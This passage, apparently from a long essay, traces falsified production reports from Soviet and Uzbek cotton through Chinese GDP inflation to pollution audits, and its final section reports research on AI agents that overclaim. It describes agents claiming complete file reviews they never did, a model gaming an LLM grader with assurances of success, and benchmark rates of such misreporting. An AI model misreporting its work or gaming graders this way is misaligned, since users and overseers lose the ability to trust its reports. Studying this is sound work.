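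Others have questioned Moscow's motives. In *Soviet Use of Corruption Purges as a Control Mechanism*, Staples (2008) sees the purges as a continuation of Brezhnev's policy towards the non-Russian republics. Brown's *Qoralash* examines how the Soviet press turned false cotton reports into a story about Uzbek backwardness. When a Spectator reporter visited Uzbekistan in 1988 for *The Kingdom of Tamburlaine*, people asked why corrupt officials in Ukraine and Byelorussia had so far escaped trial.

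The earlier Soviet cases count against the strongest version of both explanations. Officials in Ryazan, Zhitomir and Kalinin had falsified deliveries in much the same way, so the practice was not unique to Uzbekistan. It also did not require a colonial relationship, since Ryazan is in the Russian heartland. The colonial argument is better at explaining why so much of Uzbekistan grew cotton, and why its leaders could not simply switch to another crop when the target proved too high.

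A high quota explains why officials would report cotton that didn't exist, but not why they would keep the money paid for it. The state reportedly paid 757 million rubles for false cotton in 1983. If officials embezzled about 250 million of that, they stole about a third. The rest may have gone on farm costs, wages or bribes that investigators never traced. On these figures, theft was a large part of the fraud but probably not its only purpose.

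Uzbek leaders also had some choice. Rashidov could have admitted a shortfall, as Tula's leaders did in 1960, though he might have lost his post. A farm foreman had much less freedom to refuse, so the defence of only following orders is more convincing for him than for the party leaders who gave the orders.

### Sandbags in 2018

Uzbekistan kept the quotas after independence. According to Open Society Foundations (2014), the government set cotton targets for local authorities each year, and they assigned quotas to individual farmers. Farmers rented their land from the state and had to sell their cotton to it at artificially low prices. A *hokim*, the appointed head of a district or province, could lose his post for missing the target, and a farmer who missed his quota could lose his land or be prosecuted.

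In October 2018, workers at a cotton collection point in Boz district, in the eastern province of Andijan, found sandbags in the deliveries. Kun.uz's *Cotton harvest is mixed with sand bags in Andijan* quotes an employee who counted between two and fifteen bags in each trailer. Workers, who still called the practice *pripiska*, told the news site that the district head had ordered it because he feared a reprimand from the provincial head. A deputy district head said he knew nothing about it.

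To report an invented ton of cotton, a weigher has to write down a number he has not seen on the scales, but a trailer full of sand gives him a real weight to record. The ginning plant then has to get rid of the sand, which it can record as dirt. When workers reported bags of sand to the plant's director, he told them the sand would be useful to the factory.

The staff had no safe way to stop the fraud. The administration told them, "do your work quietly", and one worker said the police and other inspectors already knew. A manager said the district head gave his orders verbally, so if anyone investigated, only the people who had signed the receipts would appear guilty. The lack of written orders also limits what outsiders can establish. The workers' accounts agree with one another, but the workers spoke anonymously.

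Another case that month looks more like ordinary theft. Kun.uz's *The Prosecutor General's office reveals fraudulence in the cotton harvesting campaign* (2018) reported that prosecutors had accused a tractor driver in Shofirkan, a district of Bukhara province, of conspiring with farm managers to register 460 kilograms of cotton that did not exist. The false cotton, worth 1.6 million sums (then about 200 US dollars), made up about 11 percent of the 4,236 kilograms recorded as sold. At Boz, by contrast, the sandbags had reportedly been arriving for more than a week with the knowledge of the police.

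### Quotas without state purchases

In 2020 the government announced that it would stop buying cotton and grain directly from farmers. Private companies called clusters, which process cotton and make textiles, now buy the crop. But Human Rights Watch's *Farmers Have No Freedom*, published in February 2026 with the Uzbek Forum for Human Rights, found that in practice farmers must still meet quotas for cotton and wheat on land they lease from the state.

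The two organisations interviewed 75 farmers between 2023 and 2025. Farmers described officials who insulted, threatened and sometimes beat them for falling behind, and in a few cases police detained people who had not met their quotas. Local authorities also threatened to take their land. Officials base the quotas on assessments of what the land can yield, but these do not always reflect soil quality or water supply. The government largely rejected the findings and pointed to new laws that protect farmers.

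Under the new system, a private company that pays by weight loses money if it accepts sand, so it has more reason to check the trailer than a state plant with an output target. However, some clusters have paid farmers late, only in part or not at all, and a company that does not pay loses much less by signing for cotton it has not received. Farmers may also have reason to understate a good harvest, since officials have seized wheat that farmers grew beyond the contracted amount.

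Human Rights Watch presents evidence of coercion, unpaid debts and land seizures, but not of false output figures. The cases from Boz and Shofirkan predate the 2020 reform. Some officials still punish farmers for missing a quota, so one of the main motives for false reports remains, but whether farmers and collection points have continued to report nonexistent cotton since 2020 is undocumented.

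## Regional output figures in China since the 1990s

China abandoned central planning long ago, and most firms now decide what to make and where to sell it. Local officials have growth targets instead of delivery quotas. The most important target is for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value that everyone in an area adds to the economy in a year. This change removed one obstacle to false reports. A Soviet factory that reported steel it had not made needed its buyer to go along with the false report. GDP is not delivered to anyone, so officials can overstate it without leaving a customer short.

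### Growth and promotion

Higher levels of government appoint the leaders of China's provinces, cities, counties and townships, whose governments carry out over 70 percent of public spending. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Chen, Chen and colleagues trace the pressure on local figures to the late 1990s, when the party's personnel department began to judge officials partly on their area's economic growth and fiscal revenue. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Wei Xiong, who co-wrote the famine study by Fan and colleagues, describes the result as a tournament between officials of the same rank.

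Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, notes that connections, education and success in collecting revenue may count for more than GDP in promotions at the highest levels. But Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, points out that Beijing has few other ways to judge local leaders because it cannot rely on the press or on protests to reveal what is happening.

Good Authority's *Here’s why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable* describes a working paper in which very few provinces reported growth below their targets and many reported growth just above them. Soviet managers' claims of 100 or 101 percent of quota formed a similar pattern. The Chinese pattern could also reflect real effort, since a governor who expects to fall short can build more roads to raise growth.

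Some provinces may even understate their output. Xiong mentions the argument that a fast-growing province such as Guangdong can easily meet its target, and so has reason to report less, pass less tax to Beijing and keep something in reserve for a worse year.

### Changing a firm's return

Local statistical bureaus base their GDP figures mainly on surveys of larger firms. The industrial survey covers state-owned firms and private firms with annual sales above a threshold, which rose from 5 million to 20 million yuan in 2011. A firm adds to GDP only its value added, which is its sales minus the goods and services it bought from others. The industrial survey stopped recording value added after 2008, so the bureaus now estimate it from sales.

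Suppose a county has ten factories that each sold goods worth 100 million yuan last year and 105 million this year. Their output has grown by 5 percent, but the county's target is 10 percent. If each factory adds 5 million yuan of imaginary sales to its survey return, the county meets its target. The factories need not pay tax on those sales if they leave them out of their tax returns. They may also want to please the county, since local governments do favours for many private businesses.

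The government of Yunnan, a province in southwestern China, ranked its 129 counties every quarter on measures that included growth in industrial output and investment. In one county, Shuangjiang, 34 industrial firms reported 3.5 billion yuan of false output between 2022 and 2024, according to an official notice described by the Korean broadcaster SBS (2026). That averages about 34 million yuan per firm per year.

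Investment figures are even easier to invent, because local governments report them project by project and they need not match any firm's accounts. Chen and colleagues write that nobody audited these reports and that false ones had no consequences. The notice on Yunnan also covers Shuangbai county, which used false records for 284 projects to report more than 4 billion yuan of investment.

A growth target makes this kind of false reporting hard to stop, because each year's growth is measured from the figure reported the year before. If the ten factories really grow by 5 percent a year but report 10 percent, their reported output is 20 percent too high after four years. If a new county leader then insists on accurate figures, reported output falls by 13 percent in a year when real output grew by 5 percent. The leader would do better to announce that the predecessor's figures were false and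 start again from a lower base.

### Why the provinces added up to more than the country

Local statistical bureaus are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing, but local governments fund them and decide who gets promoted. Local leaders therefore have much the same power over statisticians as they gained in 1958. For this reason, the national bureau makes its own estimate from firms' returns, economic censuses and records such as customs data and vehicle registrations, rather than simply adding up the provincial figures.

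In the mid-1990s the provinces' combined GDP was 4 to 6 percent below the national figure. After 2003 it was above the national figure, and the gap settled at about 5 percent, though it could be wider in a single year. For 2015 the provinces reported a combined 72.5 trillion yuan and the national bureau reported 67.7 trillion, a difference of 7 percent, according to Caixin's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017).

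Chen and colleagues find that since 2003 the entire gap has come from industry, or from investment if GDP is measured by spending. In 2016 the provinces' investment exceeded the national figure by about 13 percent of GDP. The provinces offset most of this excess in their trade figures. If a province reports output of 100, consumption of 50 and investment of 65, it has apparently used 15 more than it produced, so its statisticians record net imports of 15 without any trade data to support the number. When many provinces do this, their combined recorded net imports far exceed China's, although trade between provinces should cancel out. The national bureau ignores these figures and uses customs records.

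Some of the excess may be double counting. Binhai, a development zone in the northern port city of Tianjin, used to count all the activity of companies registered there, even when it took place elsewhere. If a company registered in Binhai produced 60 units of output there and 40 in another province, Binhai could report 100 and the other province 40, for a total of 140 instead of 100.

The national bureau has far better evidence for its correction than Tan Zhenlin had when he discounted the 1958 harvest reports, but it does not publish corrected figures for each province. Chen and colleagues suggest that it wants to avoid confronting provincial party secretaries, some of whom sit on the Politburo and far outrank the bureau's head.

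### Liaoning, Inner Mongolia and Binhai

In January 2017 Chen Qiufa, the governor of the northeastern province of Liaoning, told its legislature that cities and counties there had falsified fiscal revenue and other data from 2011 to 2014. They inflated revenue by about 20 percent overall and more than doubled it in some counties. According to a Reuters report cited by Fortune (2015), one county overstated its 2013 revenue by 847 million yuan, or 127 percent. Wu (2017), in *Liaoning admits to falsifying data*, reports that the governor quoted the National Audit Office's finding of "large-scale financial deception at city and county levels".

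A year later, three more places corrected their figures for 2016:

| Place | Figure | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | Industrial output | Cut by 40% (290 billion yuan) |
| Inner Mongolia | Fiscal revenue | Cut by 26% (53 billion yuan) |
| Binhai, Tianjin | GDP | Cut by 33.4%, from 1 trillion to 665 billion yuan |
| Baotou, Inner Mongolia | Fiscal revenue | Cut by about half, from 27.1 to about 13 billion yuan |

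The percentages for Inner Mongolia come from the official news agency Xinhua, as reported by The Star's *Another Chinese city admits fake economic data* (2018), and the amounts in yuan come from CCAS's *Inner Mongolia and Tianjin Municipality Revise Their 2016 GDP Figures Downwards*. Caixin's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018) gives the figures for Baotou and explains that Binhai's cut was partly due to a change of method, in which the zone stopped counting activity that took place elsewhere. The 33.4 percent therefore does not measure falsification alone. Tianjin's government said that Binhai's error had not affected the city's overall GDP.

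A false figure for one year distorts the growth rate calculated for the next. Baotou's revenue in 2017 was 13.76 billion yuan, about 6 percent more than it had actually collected in 2016 but 49.3 percent less than the false 2016 figure.

Inflated figures cost these places money. In Xiong's model, a province collects tax at a rate *t* on its true GDP, *Y*, and sends Beijing a share *c* of the GDP it reports, *Y′*, so it keeps *tY* − *cY′*. With a true GDP of 1,000, a *t* of 20 percent and a *c* of 10 percent, a province keeps 100 if it reports accurately and 80 if it reports 1,200. Because Liaoning inflated its figures, it had to send more to Beijing and got less back. A city party chief there said the exaggeration cost local taxpayers an extra 1,000 yuan each per year.

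Officials also have a reason to confess to inflating output, because a poorer province can ask Beijing for more support. Xiong warns that new leaders may have exaggerated how much their predecessors lied. The new leaders also risked little by speaking up. The finance ministry called Liaoning's false data a "severe breach of national law" but praised the officials who had admitted it, according to Caixin's *Finance Ministry Calls Liaoning Data Inflation ‘Severe Breach of National Law’* (2017). Central investigators had already found false data in Liaoning, so the falsification there is well established. The exact amounts are less certain, because the governments that reported them stood to gain from a large correction.

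Official bodies have also found falsification elsewhere. In December 2017 the National Audit Office criticised cities and counties in Chongqing, Yunnan, Jilin and Hunan for inflating their revenue. Asia Times (2017) cites a Financial Times analysis of other provinces, which depended on commodities even more than Liaoning did but reported no similar downturn. That is a good reason to check their figures, but it doesn't prove falsification.

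### Checking growth against tax records

Chen and colleagues use value-added tax records because local officials would not want to inflate them. Firms pay this tax on their sales minus their purchases, and a computer network lets the tax authorities compare what a seller declares with what the buyer deducts. Until 2016 the central government took 75 percent of the revenue, so a county that overstated it would have owed money on sales that never took place.

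The method assumes that true industrial output grows at the same rate as revenue from the tax. Between 2009 and 2016, official industrial output grew 3.4 percentage points a year faster than the revenue. Industry makes up about a third of the economy, so this alone takes about 1.1 points off annual GDP growth. Similar corrections to trade and construction take off more:

| Average growth of GDP before inflation adjustment, 2010–2016 | Percent a year |
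|---|---|
| Official figure | 11.5 |
| Industry corrected | 10.4 |
| Industry, wholesale and retail corrected | 10.0 |
| Construction corrected as well | 9.7 |

By this estimate, the national bureau's correction was about right until 2007 or 2008. Local exaggeration then grew, but the correction did not.

The main weakness is that tax revenue can fall behind output for reasons other than false reporting. The economist David Dollar, in another comment published with the paper, points out that China restored tax exemptions for many exports during the 2008 financial crisis, so factories could export more without paying more tax. Chang-Tai Hsieh, one of the paper's authors, replied that exporters got their relief as refunds and that he and his colleagues had used revenue before refunds. Dollar's point concerns goods that were never taxed, so Hsieh's reply answers it only if there were few such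 goods. Xiong adds that Liaoning, Inner Mongolia and Tianjin also admitted to inflating tax revenue, despite the cost.

Chen and colleagues therefore try a second method. They estimate how each province's industrial output related to its electricity use, rail freight, foreign trade, national tax payments and night-time lights before 2008, then use that relationship to predict its output afterwards. Without the lights and tax data, the method gives growth of 10.9 percent a year, only 0.6 percentage points below the official figure.

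Dollar shows that the two methods' results differ mainly for 2010 and 2011. For those years, growth was overstated by 3.3 percentage points a year according to the tax method, but slightly understated according to the other. For 2012 to 2016, the tax method gives an overstatement of 1.3 points a year and the other method gives 1.0. An overstatement of about one point a year is therefore much better supported than the 1.8 points that Chen and colleagues emphasise.

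The tax method also shows that Liaoning and Inner Mongolia overstated their GDP, but its estimates do not closely match the official corrections. By this method, Liaoning's 2015 GDP was about 9 percent too high, whereas the province's revised figure for 2016 was 22 percent below the 2015 figure, partly because of a real recession. For Inner Mongolia, the estimate was 15 percent and the official cut was about 11 percent.

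### Electricity use when leaders change

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Liaoning's party secretary and later China's premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made". He preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. Wallace uses electricity consumption to test whether provinces inflate their reported growth when it matters most for their leaders' careers.

He subtracts growth in electricity use from GDP growth for 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, then compares years in which a province changed its governor or party secretary with other years. Outgoing leaders may want a good final result, and new ones a strong start. If officials inflate GDP in those years but leave the less closely watched electricity figures alone, the gap between the two growth rates should widen.

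The gap widened by about one percentage point. Three of the four versions of this estimate are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Quarterly data for 2001 to 2008 give larger effects, of 1.2 to 1.6 points.

The growth may also have been real. A leader hoping for promotion could spend heavily on services or construction, which might raise GDP more than electricity use. Wallace still finds the effect after controlling for the size of the service sector and growth in construction, but this does not rule out other kinds of spending. Pressure on officials can also distort electricity figures. Around 2000, a policy of closing small coal mines led officials to underreport coal use, and a later correction made reported electricity growth jump.

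The test also cannot detect steady exaggeration. If a province added two percentage points to its growth every year, the gap between GDP and electricity would not widen when its leaders changed. Good Authority's *China inflates its GDP statistics* notes that unreliable figures when leaders change do not mean that the figures are biased over the longer run.

### How wrong the national figures are

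Even Hsieh does not think China's national statistics are very far off. He told the conference where he presented the paper that the discrepancies were similar to those in other countries, and that the economy had obviously grown fast. Stanley Fischer, another economist there, thought the correction seemed small compared with the 15 percent of GDP that official figures in Western economies miss because of the black market. But small errors in annual growth accumulate, and by 2016 the official figure for real GDP was about 13 percent higher than the one Chen and colleagues calculated.

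Others argue that the national figures miss some output. Eswar Prasad said at the same conference that services had grown quickly in areas where tax is hard to collect, so GDP might be undercounted. *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*, a 2017 paper by Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, uses satellite images of night-time lights. However, Hu and Yao, who also used night-time lights, found about twice as much overstatement as Chen and colleagues did.

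The quality of the figures also varies by region. Dollar finds no large distortion with either method in Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shandong, the big coastal provinces that produce much of China's GDP. With both methods, he finds that ten provinces in the northeast and the interior overstated their GDP by at least 5 percent in 2015. The reliable coastal figures limit the distortion in the national total.

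The national bureau may have its own reasons to avoid bad news, since the government announces a national growth target in advance. Prasad recalled a former senior official who calculated his own measure of GDP and presented it to China's cabinet. Two weeks later the bureau wrote to tell him that no other institution could legally collect data on GDP.

### Direct reporting and new penalties

In 2012 the national bureau began requiring firms to enter their figures directly into an online database that it controls, so local statisticians could no longer change a return on its way to Beijing. But county officials can still tell a firm what to enter, and the false returns from Shuangjiang date from a decade after the reform.

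The bureau also planned to take charge of provincial GDP accounts from 2019, so that they would add up to roughly the national figure. The gap between the provincial total and the national figure had already narrowed to 2.8 trillion yuan by 2016, from 4.7 trillion the year before. Central control should make it harder for a governor to change his province's total. It also makes the gap less useful as a warning sign, because figures that the same office compiles will agree even if they are based on false returns from firms.

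China revised its Statistics Law in 2024, too late to prevent most of the false reporting in Shuangjiang. In October 2026 the national bureau published stricter rules for firms that seriously falsify their statistics. Xinhua (2026) reports that from December the bureau will name these firms publicly for one to three years, instead of one, and make them wait a year, rather than six months, before applying to clear their record. The rules replace a version in force since May 2022, according to National Business Daily (2026). They give firms more reason to refuse a county's request for a false return, but the penalties do not apply to the officials who make such requests.

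The notice that described the Yunnan cases did criticise governments. It reported that Haicheng, a city in Liaoning, paid 4.98 million yuan in 2024 for advice from an organisation that ranks China's top 100 counties. The following year the city rose from 118th to 91st on the ranking's objective indicators. In June 2026, *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) reported further cases, which emerged during a campaign to give officials a "correct view of political performance".

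These cases show that local falsification continued until at least 2024, but not whether it has become rarer. The number of exposed cases could rise because officials are lying more or because investigators are looking harder, and neither the notice nor the new rules include the number of false returns found in earlier years.

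## Two field tests of independent checks

The number of exposed frauds is a poor guide to how well a check works, and none of the historical cases shows what managers would have reported if someone else had measured their output. Two studies, one in India and one in China, provide better evidence because they compare reports made under different checks at nearly the same time. Both concern pollution, so the people being checked benefit from low figures rather than high ones. Otherwise, a factory that must stay below a pollution limit is in much the same position as a Soviet director who had to reach 100 percent of his quota.

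### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator.

The court that created the scheme set rules to prevent cheating. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But a strict auditor still risked losing customers to a lenient one. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) for an audit, less than the roughly 40,000 rupees it cost to take and analyse the samples at a typical textile plant. At that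 price, many auditors probably did not take all the samples. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

### The trial

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose these plants at random, so they should have differed from the rest only by chance. The trial covered the 2009 and 2010 audits.

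| | Ordinary audits | Trial audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, testing for the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of plants with ordinary audits. The auditors of those plants did not know anyone would check their work.

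For dust in chimney gases, the auditors in the ordinary group reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent of readings above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Like the Soviet managers who claimed 100 or 101 percent of their quota, the auditors had chosen figures that met the requirement without attracting attention. They also reported some very clean plants as just under the limit, perhaps because writing down such a figure was cheaper than measuring.

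Across all the pollutants, about 56 percent of the colleges' readings in the ordinary group were within the limits, compared with about 85 percent of the auditors' readings. The gap was 29 percentage points in the ordinary group and about 5 in the trial group, so false reports of compliance were roughly 80 percent less common in the trial group.

Plants knew when their auditor was coming, so some may have run their cleaning equipment only that day. Because the colleges came unannounced, this could explain part of the gap. But it does not easily explain why so many readings were just below the limit, and plants in the trial had at least as much reason to clean up for a visit.

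In 2010, 15 audit firms worked in both groups at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the trial's rules. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the trial.

### Cleaner plants, but few more within the limit

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the trial group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

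The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. One water test, which measures organic pollution by how much oxygen the waste water uses up, helps explain why. The limit for plants that discharge directly is 30 milligrams per litre, but the average reading was 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A reduction of 0.3 standard deviations, the average for water pollutants, would lower the reading by about 60 milligrams per litre and still leave the average plant far above the limit.

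The regulator's penalties gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to cut pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The Soviet party control commission, by contrast, punished large frauds no more severely than small ones. If the Gujarat regulator had also ignored the size of violations, accurate reports would probably have done less to reduce pollution.

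Even under the new audits, about 30 percent of plants in the trial group submitted no audit each year, much the same as before. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Why the parts of the package cannot be separated

Every plant in the trial group got the same package, so the trial measured only the combined effect. The researchers would have needed several groups to test random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements separately, and 473 plants were too few. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, if a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a lenient auditor would attract more work.

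Higher fees alone do not seem to have been enough to make auditors take proper samples. The researchers estimate that an auditor who began taking them spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who expected no check could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings. Even the accuracy bonus, worth at most 17,500 rupees an audit, would not have covered the average cost of measuring. The auditors who took samples probably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their certification.

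There is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. When it began in the second year, reported pollution in the trial group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the mix of audit firms also changed, and the auditors had by then seen how the formula scored their first-year reports.

### Automatic monitors in China

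In Gujarat the researchers changed who the auditors worked for, while the Chinese government tried to automate the measurement. From 2005 it judged city leaders partly on environmental results, which gave those leaders a reason to report clean air. After declaring a "war on pollution" in 2013, it had automatic monitoring stations built in nearly every city.

Cities switched to automatic monitoring on different days, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used these dates to look for earlier tampering. A city might report an average of 70 micrograms of dust per cubic metre in the weeks before the switch and 95 in the weeks after it. The switch itself would not raise real pollution. A change in the weather could coincide with the switch in one city, but this is very unlikely to happen in city after city on different dates.

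The study combines 654 comparisons of this kind, known as regression discontinuity designs. Reported levels of PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across, rose by 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed higher. A summary by the American Economic Association gives the average rise across cities as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, about 30 percent of the average level after automation, so the earlier reports had left out roughly that share of the pollution the machines recorded.

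The estimated change was positive in more than 70 percent of the cities, though only 33 of the increases were statistically significant. This is good evidence that underreporting was widespread, but it does not identify every city that did it. Readings could also have jumped without any false reporting if the new instruments gave higher readings than the old ones for the same air, and the timing alone cannot rule this out.

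People searched online for face masks and air filters more often after automation, which suggests that the earlier figures had led some of them to underestimate the danger. Axbard and Deng, in *Informed Enforcement*, found that real-time monitors also led officials to increase enforcement against local polluters and lowered pollution, especially where officials had little room to manipulate the data.

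### Cotton in the sensors

Automation protected readings on their way to Beijing, much as the online database protected firms' returns, but city environmental bureaus still looked after the stations. In 2015 the environment ministry said that some local officials had tampered with or invented air pollution figures, and it announced a two-year investigation, according to Dialogue Earth's *China promises crackdown on fake air quality data*.

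A common trick was to spray water near a station, which washes particles out of the air. In the city of Xi'an, officials blocked the sensors with cotton. AFP's *Chinese officials 'interfered' with air pollution data* (2016) reports that abnormal readings alerted the national authorities and that police arrested several suspects. The officials sometimes took the cotton out when the readings became too low and put it back when pollution rose, apparently to avoid suspicion.

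In December 2016 China made tampering with air pollution data a crime, after what Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016) calls a string of scandals involving environmental officials. Company executives had previously faced up to 15 days in detention. Firms still altered their own monitors. The following spring, inspectors found a porcelain manufacturer in Henan whose monitor showed negative sulphur dioxide emissions, according to Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). Negative emissions are physically impossible, but more careful tampering would have been much harder to spot.

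### How cities won over the new operators

In 2016 China's central government took the air monitoring stations from the cities and gave them to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms, and spread each firm's work over several provinces to keep the firms from getting too close to local officials. As designed, this was very close to an independent check.

But cities could still offer the firms other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus signed with the six firms between 2015 and 2018, generally for extra monitoring in industrial zones and less urban areas. In 2015, city-firm pairs that did any business during that period signed a contract in 12.5 percent of quarters. After the reform, the share rose by about 17 percentage points more for the firm that ran the city's stations than for the other five.

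Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported 3 to 5 percent less pollution, while satellite estimates for the same places showed no significant change. The increase in contracts came from cities whose party secretaries were 57 or younger at the time of the March 2018 National People's Congress, when many promotions take place. Cities with secretaries aged 58 or older, who were too close to retirement to expect promotion, showed no increase. Cities with these contracts also became less likely to punish polluters near the stations than polluters farther away.

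This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because cities chose when to sign contracts. Satellite estimates also follow ground readings only loosely, so they could miss a real improvement of a few percent. But Fisman and colleagues found no decline in reported pollution before the contracts, and they would have expected one if cities were rewarding firms that had already been lenient. The age pattern is also hard to explain if the cities only wanted more monitoring equipment.

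Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130 percent of the improvement from the 2016 reform in cities that signed these contracts. This estimate is less certain than their main result. It applies only to cities with high initial pollution, and its benchmark for the improvement comes from Axbard and Deng, who studied the earlier introduction of real-time monitors rather than the transfer to private firms.

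The 35 percent jump after automation was much larger than the 3 to 5 percent decline after the contracts, so the new tampering probably did not cancel most of the gain in accuracy. But the two figures cover different pollutants and cities, and the data on contracts end in 2018, so they do not show whether collusion later grew or disappeared.

### When the top wants the false figure

The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that a checker's pay and independence affect what he reports, since the same firms reported differently under different rules. The Chinese contracts suggest that a checker has to be independent in all his business with the people he checks. Beijing paid the monitoring firms for their readings, but a city could still reward them through a separate contract.

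In both places, however, somebody above the people being checked wanted accurate figures. Gujarat's regulator helped design the trial and punished heavy polluters. China's central government took the stations away from the cities to stop local officials from interfering with the readings. Neither study tested what happens when the authority that appoints the checker prefers the false figure.

That was often the problem in the Soviet Union and in China under Mao. Inspectors in Ryazan found false meat reports in 1959, but the region's leaders went to Moscow and got the inquiry stopped. Paying those inspectors from a central pool would not have helped, because Moscow already employed them. In China, Mao treated complete disbelief in the harvest figures as a political offence. A random draw could have sent an honest inspector to every commune but would not have protected him when he reported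 what he found.

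## AI agents that report unfinished work as done

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. A language-model agent connects a language model to tools so it can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps without a person directing each one. When it stops, it writes a final message describing what it did. A user who has handed over several hours of work may read only this message, so the agent, like a Soviet factory director, writes the report by which others judge its work. An agent overclaims when it reports having done more of a task than its actions support.

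Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a person or another language model.

### How a grader can reward a claim

Suppose an agent has to review 100 documents and reads only 60, and the grader sees little besides the final report. A claim of a complete review scores 1 if the grader accepts it. An honest report of 60 documents scores 0.3, and a false claim that the grader detects scores −1. If the grader checks a share *q* of all claims, and a check always exposes a false one, the average score of a false claim is:

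(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*

This is more than 0.3 whenever *q* is below 0.35. Unless the grader checks more than 35 percent of claims, training favours the false report. Other scores move the break-even point:

| Change to the example | A false claim scores higher if the share checked is below |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Honest partial report scores 0 | 50% |
| Honest partial report scores 0.6 | 20% |
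| Detected false claim scores 0 | 70% |
| Detected false claim scores −3 | 17.5% |
| Checks miss half of the false claims | 70% |

A grader that gives no credit for partial work resembles a bonus paid only when a quota is met. Many coding tasks are graded this way because the tests either pass or fail. Giving more credit for honest partial reports reduces the checking needed to deter false ones, but it also encourages agents to stop early. If an honest partial report scores 0.6 and finished work scores 1, an agent gains only 0.4 by finishing.

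The agent does not have to work out the odds, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common either way. Many training methods also give a single score to a whole run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that an unchecked step can then become more common simply because it occurred in a run that scored well.

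Language models used as graders may give too much weight to confident language, as they did in a study by Advani and colleagues cited in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026). None of the graders in that study scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims of success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to exploit this weakness. The model was supposed to predict what an agent's tools would return, but it began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the grader without making the predictions more accurate.

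### Reviews of files that agents never opened

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test in which agents are asked to review a set of files. The five tasks include auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within the amount of text each model can handle at once, and nothing is broken or missing, so the agents could have done everything the user asked.

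The researchers tested twelve models, generally with 20 runs per task. They compared each final report with the transcript, which records every command the agent ran and its output. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the transcript. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 percent.

Another language model then sorted the reports on these incomplete reviews. Some disclosed the gap, some did not mention it, and some explicitly claimed a complete review:

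| Model | Incomplete reviews | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 (20%) | 213 (28%) | 409 (53%) |

Smyth and colleagues count both silence and false claims as misleading, which gives a rate of 80 percent. Counting silence is reasonable, since the instructions asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review. But the choice affects how models compare. Grok-4.6 made few explicit false claims, yet three quarters of its incomplete reviews gave the user no warning.

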